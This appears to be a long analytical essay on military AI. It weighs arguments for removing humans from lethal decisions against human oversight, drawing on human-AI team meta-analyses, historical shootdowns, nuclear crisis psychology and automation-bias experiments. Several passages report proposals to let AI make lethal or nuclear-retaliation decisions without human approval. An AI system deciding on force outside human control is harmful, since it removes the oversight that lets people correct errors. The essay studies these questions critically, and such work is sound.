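Amoroso and colleagues fear a "procedural façade of control". They want a treaty, or at least national military manuals, to require better interfaces, clear responsibilities and training in scepticism. But if commanders hold back unchecked targets, some of those might be launchers about to fire on friendly troops. At 600 nominations a day, the ten reviewers would leave 360 unexamined. The lawyers' argument establishes what a commander must do, but not that an army that complies will keep up with one that doesn't.

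### The case for letting machines decide

Hill and Gerras think human approval will not keep up. They quote Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Their alternative is "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal and other high-stakes decisions themselves under great uncertainty.

Their first essay, War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, questions the belief that human intuition is indispensable. It concedes that experienced firefighters often make good decisions within moments by matching a fire to earlier ones. But the psychologist Paul Meehl found that crude statistical formulas matched or beat clinicians' predictions. Daniel Kahneman's explanation for the difference was that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular, people can practise repeatedly, and they get quick, clear feedback. War seldom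 meets any of these conditions, and people who make bad decisions may die before they can learn from them. Hill and Gerras therefore want to treat human superiority as a hypothesis to test.

They then attack the official American approach, which they call "humans with AI". They reconstruct its logic in four steps.

1. Humans have valuable decision-making abilities that machines cannot replicate.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that humans cannot replicate.
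3. Humans and machines together have more abilities than either has alone.
4. Therefore, humans and machines working together will outperform either working alone.

Hill and Gerras reject the conclusion even if the premises are true. A team may have an ability but fail to use it at the right moment, and a person placed inside a machine-speed system may slow or corrupt the rest of it.

In the final essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) add that rivals will build such systems anyway. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, authoritarian rulers have reason to fear their own soldiers, and both governments worry about an American lead. Hill and Gerras conclude that the United States should build them too and test them against human experts in simulated battles. In their view, only repeated failure after decades of effort and vast spending would show that the machines cannot win. They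 also want arms control, which they think a country can lead only from a position of strength.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments relevant to the fourth step, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

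Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Teams beat both when the person was the stronger party (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). On tasks that required choosing between set options, as a reviewer of nominations does, teams did worse than the better party alone (−0.27). In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these experiments mostly tested something close to final authority over AI advice.

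Two tasks from one of those experiments show how the fourth step can fail while the third holds. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was below the AI's score. If people and the AI erred independently, at least one would have been right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews. So in both tasks people and the AI may well have had more ability together than either had alone, but people judging the reviews often failed to recognise when the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

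Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 result, so it does not show that teams have got worse. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks of their work.

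These results count against the fourth step as a general rule, but they do not establish that machines should decide in war. The experiments varied enormously, and the averages come from tasks such as classifying images, where researchers knew the right answer and nobody was trying to deceive the AI. The comparison with the better party also uses hindsight, because a commander has to choose between person and machine before knowing which will do better. Accuracy scores also count all errors equally, which is the weakness shown in the veto example.

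The experiments also do not test the mechanism that Hill and Gerras describe, a bottleneck caused by machine speed. Many of these teams lost accuracy in conditions nothing like a battle. If the same happens in war, slowing the pace may be necessary for good review but not enough.

The update also found that teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task, an alternative that both camps tend to neglect. The 2024 study found only three experiments with such a fixed division, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The newer finding is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that it does not show that dividing the task caused the improvement. In targeting, software might detect vehicles while officers investigate who is near them, rather than officers being asked to approve a finished recommendation. *From Reliability to Fit*,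 another paper from the Army War College, similarly seeks to preserve human judgement through the design of command structures.

### Replies to Hill and Gerras

Their case against human intuition also applies to machines. If war offers few regularities and little clear feedback, it provides poor data for training and testing software. *Meat Versus Machines* answers that newer systems learn from few examples and that a machine can survive its mistakes. But a machine that survives a mistake must still identify it, and a simulated battle contains only the surprises its designers thought of. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide.

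The view also faces practical doubts. An article in Military Strategy Magazine says the prediction that commanders will carry out AI strategies they cannot understand assumes language models are suitable for high-level military planning. It uses experiments at the Army War College to suggest that, for now, they may not be. Readers of War Room objected that the quality of a decision matters as well as its speed, and that strategic decisions rarely have to be fast. A human bottleneck is also little reason to remove people from a bombing campaign whose pace the attacker chooses.

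Hill and Dustin Blair, an army officer, have since proposed a way to keep a commander involved. Several independently developed AIs would analyse the same problem, much as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data. The commander would receive a recommendation only if the systems agreed, and a person would investigate if they disagreed. Hill and Blair write that without such a filter, human oversight either becomes rubber-stamping or slows decisions down.

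How much the filter helps depends on how independent the systems are. If two systems are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 per cent. If both rely on the same false intelligence report, they could be wrong together almost 10 per cent of the time, and their agreement would make the commander more confident in the error. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from one company to audit the work of models from another, and they acknowledge that different families of model may make similar mistakes.

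### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces have let machines make air defence decisions for decades, and both camps can cite two shootdowns by American Patriot systems during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no reply from the Tornado's identification equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

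The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss described several of the problems that critics now fear from AI. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, though criteria based only on the missiles Iraq had would have been safer. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

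Those who want slower decisions think the Tornado crew died because the battery's operators had formal authority but lacked the time, information or habits to use it. Hill and Gerras could reply that the human decision added nothing, and that against a real anti-radiation missile, operators who hesitated might have lost their radar and perhaps their lives. But the false classification came from the machine, and a fully automatic battery with the same criteria would presumably have fired too, so removing the operators would have saved time but not prevented the shootdown.

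A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed Patriot's performance recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It noted that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. With hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same error rate would have mattered far less, and pausing over each warning could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

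## The argument that fear and pride distort crisis command

The Patriot crews of 2003 had about a minute to judge a single aircraft, while a president warned of a nuclear attack may have ten minutes to judge what a rival government is doing. The concern here is with the person who decides, since nobody expects that president to drift into approving hundreds of recommendations a day, and no nuclear state openly proposes to let software make the decision. The argument has four steps.

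1. In a crisis, leaders decide while they fear attack and worry about how rivals, allies and voters will judge their resolve.
2. Fear and concern for status distort judgement in ways that psychologists have documented.
3. Politics reserves these decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons, more firmly for a human than any others in war.
4. Human authority is therefore most secure where human judgement may be least reliable.

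Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, argue for the first two steps in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). The third comes from P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, who argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government will hand the nuclear choice to a machine. He also accepts much of the second step, since he thinks people decide badly when stressed and rushed.

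None of them draws the conclusion in the fourth step. Singer ends by asking for limits on weapons that shorten the time leaders have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) comes closer, granting that delegation to AI "could lead to more rational decision-making", but it discusses delegation as a danger.

### Fear, anger and status

In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026) summarise research in which frightened people rated risks as higher and chose more cautiously, while angry people rated risks as lower and took more of them. They also asked civilians and military personnel how they would feel if an adversary seriously escalated against the United States. In the military group, 89 per cent expected to feel a high level of anger and 29 per cent a high level of fear, so at least 18 per cent must have expected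 both. If those forecasts are right, anger is a bigger problem than fear. But the respondents were imagining the escalation, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

Fear can also make a leader more dangerous, depending on what the leader fears. A leader who fears nuclear war has a reason to wait, but one who fears that the other side is about to strike has a reason to strike first, and the adversary may be reasoning the same way. According to Pauly and McDermott, this mutual fear is worse when a state has set its warning systems to avoid missing a real attack, because such systems raise more false alarms.

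Pauly and McDermott count pride, shame, envy and the defence of one's honour as concerns for status, and they give special weight to revenge. Jonathan Renshon's experiment with senior officials, *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), found that fear of losing status made people more inclined to keep investing in a failing course. The effect was weaker in participants who felt powerful, so a president may be less prone to it than a subordinate whose position is insecure.

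The desire for revenge can distort judgement, but nuclear deterrence partly depends on it. Once an enemy's missiles have destroyed a country, firing back saves nobody, so a coldly rational leader might not retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear rivals to two climbers roped together at a cliff edge. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where someone might slip. Schelling attributed the danger to events outside the leaders' control, while Pauly and McDermott attribute much of it to the leaders themselves, since neither can be sure that the other won't do something suicidal in a rage. American officials have deliberately used this fear. In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that if it used chemical or biological weapons, the American people "would demand vengeance".

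Other distortions don't require strong emotion. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, held a workshop at which younger specialists worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report seven biases that came up repeatedly:

- illusion of control
- inherent bad faith, usually meaning that a leader reads whatever the rival does as hostile
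- peaceful defensive images, roughly the assumption that one's own side is plainly defensive and that the rival knows it
- perceptual bias
- interpersonal bias
- overconfidence
- worst-case thinking

Some of these biases can reinforce one another. A government that thinks its own alert is obviously defensive will see the rival's counter-alert as aggression and attribute it to bad faith. However, the workshop was meant to provoke reflection and did not measure how often any of the biases changes a decision.

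Experiments give firmer evidence on particular biases. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) cites simulated wargames in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Like Kahneman, McDermott thinks good judgement needs practice and quick feedback, which weather forecasters get but leaders in nuclear crises do not. She thinks the problem is worst under personalist rulers, who choose advisers for loyalty and have often reached power by trusting their instincts.

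The options people are shown can also change what they will accept. Post and colleagues describe a study about a fictional war with Iran that the United States was already expected to win. Participants chose between continuing the ground war and using a nuclear weapon to end it quickly. When the researchers offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians alongside one that would kill two million, more participants were willing to use a nuclear weapon. Overall, 37.4 per cent changed their preference once the less deadly strike was available. Staff or software drafting a president's options could cause the same shift even if no one intended it.

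All this makes the second step plausible for people in general, but the case is weaker for heads of government, whom researchers can rarely put into experiments. Post and colleagues reply that presidents have the same kind of brain as everyone else and that expertise does not make anyone immune. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how large the effects are in someone who has spent a career making decisions under pressure.

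### Why politics keeps the choice with one leader

The American president can order nuclear use alone, a power known as sole authority. Harry Truman claimed the decision for the presidency in the 1940s, largely to keep it out of the generals' hands. Long-range missiles later added a practical reason, because one person can decide faster than a committee. When the *New York Times* asked Donald Trump what could constrain his power abroad, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind." Post and colleagues call the remark blunt but typical of how nuclear decisions have always worked.

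China concentrates the power to launch nuclear weapons at least as much. According to Singer, its "chairman responsibility system" gives that power solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Singer adds that the Chinese military wants AI partly so that Beijing can direct operations more closely. He cites a study of more than 9,000 of the military's AI-related requests for proposals, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

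Singer's explanation is mostly about ambition and self-regard. People who reach the top of a state trust their own judgement, and he thinks they would no more let a machine make the most important decision of their lives than let it choose a Supreme Court justice. In a democracy, he argues, anyone who proposed handing over that decision would also end their own career. He thinks this is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear launches. In this argument, pride may distort the leader's decision, and it also makes the leader unwilling to give the decision up.

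Public opinion supports him up to a point. Singer reports that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country, respondents gave the lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. Respondents were generally wary of autonomous force but did not reject it. The survey did not cover nuclear weapons, where opposition might be much stronger.

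Past cases give some reason to think that leaders may cede the choice. Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, the system automated much of the process but left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats Perimeter as a precedent and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A leader who expects to die in the first strike may care more about ensuring retaliation than about keeping the choice.

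Singer also says that leaders would not blindly follow advice "contrary to their own judgment". That may well be true, but the claim does not cover advice that *agrees* with their judgement. An angry president who already wants to strike might welcome a forecast that the enemy will back down, and would still have full formal authority while relying on it. In the European workshop, participants embraced the AI's output when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not.

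### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin present the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of frightened people overriding an accurate machine. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. Recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but the ship's AEGIS system had not labelled it an airliner. The crew had entered it as unknown and assumed hostile because it had taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used.

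Operators then told the captain that the plane was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The recorded data contradicted the report of a descent, and the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. The investigation pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. The ship was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat.

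Fear seems to have caused much of the crew's error, but the equipment contributed. The large displays did not show altitude beside each aircraft's symbol, so the crew had to read changing numbers on a smaller screen and work out whether the plane was climbing. A better display might have saved the airliner even if the crew had been just as afraid. The case also does not show that an automatic ship would have held fire. AEGIS might have shot down the same plane if the crew had let it engage anything they had entered as hostile.

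The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, who was not in a gun battle at the time, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. The two captains' different conclusions suggest that the conditions in which a person decides can matter as much as having a person decide.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Petrov's case is a counterexample. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear use presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

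Petrov said he had a "funny feeling" in his gut, according to a Chatham House study of nuclear decision-making. He also doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar did not confirm the launches.

Elementary probability supports him. Suppose the chance of an American attack in a given hour is one in a million, the satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and they raise a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

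(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

Now suppose the officer puts the chance of an attack in that hour at one in a thousand, because the two governments are in a crisis. The same alarm from the same satellites then implies a probability of an attack of about 91 per cent. The difference comes from the officer's estimate before the alarm, which fear can inflate.

Soviet intelligence of the period shows how this can happen. Chatham House describes Operation RYaN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise attack by NATO. Its instructions had agents in Britain watch for larger blood supplies and new centres for blood donors, so an ordinary donation drive could be taken as a sign of war. Software that combined hundreds of such indicators might report a precise and seemingly objective probability of attack, but that probability would still reflect the fear that led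 officials to choose those indicators.

Petrov's example is weaker as a defence of presidents, because he had no power to launch anything. He was trained to understand the warning system, and his job was to judge whether a warning was sound before it reached people who could launch. The case supports putting a competent sceptic between the sensors and the leader. It does not show whether Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, would have been equally calm if Petrov had passed on the alarm as genuine.

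A second officer made a similar judgement that November, when NATO's Able Archer exercise alarmed parts of the Soviet military. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of a Soviet alert and chose not to respond with one of his own. Chatham House quotes a later official report that said he acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". That is praise for Perroots but also a criticism of the system around him, since another general with as little guidance might have had a different instinct.

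### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis involved the leaders themselves, and it lasted long enough for first reactions to fade. In the first days many of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike on the missile sites, which could have killed Soviet troops, but Kennedy moved to a blockade in the six days before his announcement. Singer notes that many of the most dangerous options came from those early days and that the administration later dropped them. He thinks people under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised.

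Concern for reputation made the Cuban missile crisis harder to settle, though it did not prevent a settlement. Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he insisted on secrecy, partly because an open trade would have looked weak to allies and voters. Nikita Khrushchev therefore had to withdraw his missiles without publicly citing the concession.

The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-armed missiles. Pauly and McDermott cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that people often mistakenly see an adversary as more united and disciplined than it is. Anyone who made that error would have assumed that Khrushchev ordered the shootdown. Kennedy's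 advisers had expected to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a plane, but Kennedy held off.

By this point both leaders seem to have been very afraid of nuclear war, and the fear made them more careful. The crisis is therefore good evidence against any simple claim that fear makes leaders reckless. Chatham House notes more generally that biases do not necessarily lead to escalation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published a related argument about human inhibitions against attacking civilians, which machines can arguably never reproduce. The argument that emotions can restrain leaders is much weaker for anger and wounded pride, and it does not apply to a leader who mainly fears being struck first.

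### What near misses cannot measure

Defenders of human command sometimes point out that people have stopped every false alarm so far. Critics answer that the world has been lucky, given how many false alarms there have been. The historical record is too limited to settle the question.

Suppose there have been ten occasions on which someone could have started a nuclear war by mistake, and nobody did. If each occasion carried the same chance of disaster *p*, and the occasions were independent, the chance of ten good outcomes would be (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. That stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 26 per cent. Ten good outcomes are therefore compatible with any risk per occasion from almost zero to about one in four. Thirty good outcomes would lower the upper limit only to about 10 per cent.

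Even those figures make human intervention look more effective than it is, because the cases that become famous are often those in which a person stepped in. Nobody knows how many near misses there have been, since governments keep many of them secret and historians disagree about which ones were serious. The record also favors incidents that ended safely, because few people would be compiling lists of near misses after a large nuclear war. None of the cases involved a real nuclear attack, so the record cannot show how often people would wrongly dismiss one.

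"Least reliable" also needs a comparison, and the phrase could have at least three meanings. It may mean that leaders in a crisis make worse decisions than officers approving planned strikes. That is plausible, because the officers decide more often and can sometimes learn what they hit, but nobody has measured both. It may also mean that the same leader decides worse in ten minutes than in six days. The Cuban missile crisis gives this some support, although it requires comparing what Kennedy did with what he might have done.

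For AI, the most important version of the argument is that a leader decides worse than software would in the same situation, and this version has the weakest evidence. A shortage of good data counts against Hill and Gerras's machines, and Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* also stresses this problem. The shortage is worst for nuclear war, for which Singer notes that there are no training data at all. He adds that adversaries would try to manipulate the system's inputs. The cases above give little help because they conflict. On the *Vincennes*, the equipment's information was better than what the crew acted on, while in 1983 the satellites were wrong and the officer was right.

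### Command as accountability

Some people defend human command because they think someone has to answer for the use of force and a machine can't. They don't claim that humans judge better. The ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) describes humans as the only accountable agents in humanitarian law. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described American policy in similar terms in November 2023. War Room reports that she said there is "always a human responsible for the use of force", which is a promise about responsibility rather than accuracy.

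On this view, the first two steps of the argument could be true and still give no reason to move the decision. Voters choose a president to decide matters of war, and they still want an elected decision-maker even when a study finds that decision-makers get angry. Courts keep human judges for similar reasons, although judges are sometimes tired or prejudiced.

The reply has limits, because accountability can become unfair when a human holds authority but has no real influence. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, as a car's front end absorbs a crash. The term fits a duty officer who passes on a false warning better than it fits a president. For a president, accountability afterwards may be worth very little, because a large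 nuclear exchange might leave no election or court in which to hold anyone responsible.

Accountability could still help before the event, because leaders who expect to answer for a decision may think harder about it. They may also worry more about looking weak, so accountability does not always favour restraint. Leaders can also get help to improve a decision and remain accountable for it, since a president who consults a sceptical adviser is just as responsible as one who does not.

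### Delegation, checking or delay

If fear and pride distort crisis decisions, the most radical response is to delegate those decisions to a machine, which has no honour to defend. War on the Rocks notes that some see delegation as potentially stabilising as well as dangerous, because an enemy might hesitate to attack if retaliation were certain and fast. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

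But that credibility comes from removing the chance to hold back. A system that followed the plan on 27 October 1962 would have bombed the anti-aircraft site. Evidence that humans judge badly therefore can't justify delegation without evidence that the machine judges better, and there is no evidence of that for nuclear crises. McDermott thinks delegation would not help, because AI copies human errors at scale and has no conscience. Her first reason is a little overstated, since software need not copy every human weakness. Still, the records of past wars it might learn from were largely made by people who were angry, frightened or overconfident, and how language models behave in simulated crises has to be tested by experiment.

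A more modest conclusion is that the leader should decide and AI should check the leader's reasoning. Software could prompt the leader to consider how likely an attack was before the alarm, list innocent explanations for a rival's alert, or flag that every option on the menu involves nuclear use. McDermott objects to delegation but supports using AI in training simulations and in practised procedures that make leaders answer questions such as "What are your critical values?" before they authorise a launch. She compares these to hospital checklists, which improved care even though many of their items seemed obvious. She also suggests that personalist rulers might tolerate such help because it does not hand power to a rival.

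This proposal fits the psychology better than delegation does, but the check is most useful when it contradicts the leader, which is when participants in the European workshop tended to ignore the AI. Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator" because it sometimes exposed hidden assumptions and sometimes strengthened overconfidence. A system that mostly agrees with its user could be worse than none. As long as there is time, it would be safer to design the software to raise objections to escalation than to have it recommend a course of action, since a bad objection wastes some time while a bad recommendation could start a war.

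The remaining option is to give the leader more advisers and more time. Post and colleagues recommend formal consultation, time to deliberate and a procedure that requires dissent. They would have advisers describe the human consequences vividly, because large numbers of deaths tend to become abstract, and present nuclear options alongside conventional ones and the option of not responding. Singer would start by limiting manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, to protect the time that good judgement needs. He argues that these missiles could cut the time for verifying an attack and choosing a response from 15–30 minutes to under 10.

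Involving more people in a decision does not necessarily improve judgement. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), with three large experiments on biases that favour aggressive choices, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better. The participants were not cabinet members, but the result casts doubt on the idea that consultation alone will calm a president.

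The historical cases suggest that an extra person needs a different view of the situation in order to help. Petrov could disagree because he had separate evidence and understood the satellites, and the captain of the *Sides* could because he was watching from outside the fight. Advisers who have all heard the same alarming briefing may lack such a view. The leader also has to be willing to listen. In 1980, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed the mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and McDermott recounts that Jimmy Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend.

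## Whether people check AI advice or defer to it

Optimists attribute over-reliance on AI to poor training and procedure, while critics expect officers to approve whatever the software recommends. Researchers can test parts of both claims by giving people correct or incorrect advice and counting how often they follow it. The results so far depend heavily on who takes part and what form the advice takes.

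### Reliance and experience with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The last five were harder because more of the aircraft was hidden.

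In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the opinion was right.

When the advice came from an AI, people with the least AI background changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The background score combined a short quiz with questions about programming, use of AI products and exposure to AI in the news. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, novices distrust AI, people with some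 knowledge rely on it too much, and experienced people use it about as much as they should.

The rate of changed answers can't establish that last part, because it counts good and bad changes alike. The most experienced people changed their answers less often than the novices, yet Horowitz and Kahn call the novices averse and the experienced people balanced. Their accuracy results are better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. But few participants had a strong AI background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right.

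Confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers on AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. Describing the AI as well tested made a clear difference only to people who already viewed AI fairly positively. If officers respond similarly, telling them that a system is well tested may increase trust among those who already favour AI but do little to persuade sceptics.

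Horowitz and Kahn defended sampling the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect ordinary people to differ from the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. In later work with Laura Resnick Samotin, they tested something close to that assumption and found a difference.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

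The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not adopt correct advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

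The 3.9 and 8.3 per cent for cadets, and the 9.0 and 18.2 per cent for civilians, measure the same kind of error over different sets of trials. The lower figures are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. The advice was wrong in about half the trials. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of their 516 trials gives 7.8 per cent, and dividing the civilians' 143 errors by half of their 1,592 trials gives 18.0 per cent. The higher figures come from a regression that used only trials with wrong advice and also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Wrong advice therefore misled cadets about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five.

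Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it, and 516 is roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. If the AI was right in about 258 of these trials, and all 229 rejections reflected aversion to algorithms, the cadets turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, which would be an extremely high rate. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, so the similar rates of about 45 per cent don't show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

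The cadets' lower error rate is sounder evidence, but its cause is uncertain. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 per cent. With two possible answers, the civilians did about as well as chance, even with no time limit. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so some of what the researchers count as automation bias may have been reasonable. The cadets' error rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment is a weak substitute for a comparison group that could do the task.

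AI training is one possible explanation. All West Point cadets study some AI, and this group scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. But in the regression, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cause might instead be military training in general, the kind of student West Point admits, or the extra care students take when the request comes from their course director. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, with men making up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians.

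The three years between the surveys also matter, because people's willingness to believe an adviser labelled "AI" could easily have changed between 2022 and 2025, when many students were using chatbots and seeing them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about AI, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Their first point is true of the task, but it doesn't show that trust in the adviser stayed the same.

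Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labeled as having finished testing as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. A good instructor would want this if the label is honest. In the experiment, though, well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others, and feedback seems to have ended with the practice rounds, so participants couldn't discover this. Calibrated trust requires learning a system's actual reliability, but the experiment measures only how people respond to a claim about it.

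The whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no participant was in danger, tired or facing a queue of other decisions. Those conditions probably matter, because people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to attend to, according to reviews of older automation research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission, in which an officer overlooks a threat because the system raised no alarm.

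The cadet study also did not involve a language model. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot", but the advice was a short statement that an algorithm had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile. A chatbot could have explained its answer and responded to doubts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, so the cadets' results may not apply to language models.

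### A false warning of nuclear attack

An undergraduate researcher designed an experiment that was closer to the situation Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. The 113 participants in its first part worked through five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 indicators of a possible North Korean attack, estimate the chance of a launch, and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher had written them to suit the experiment.

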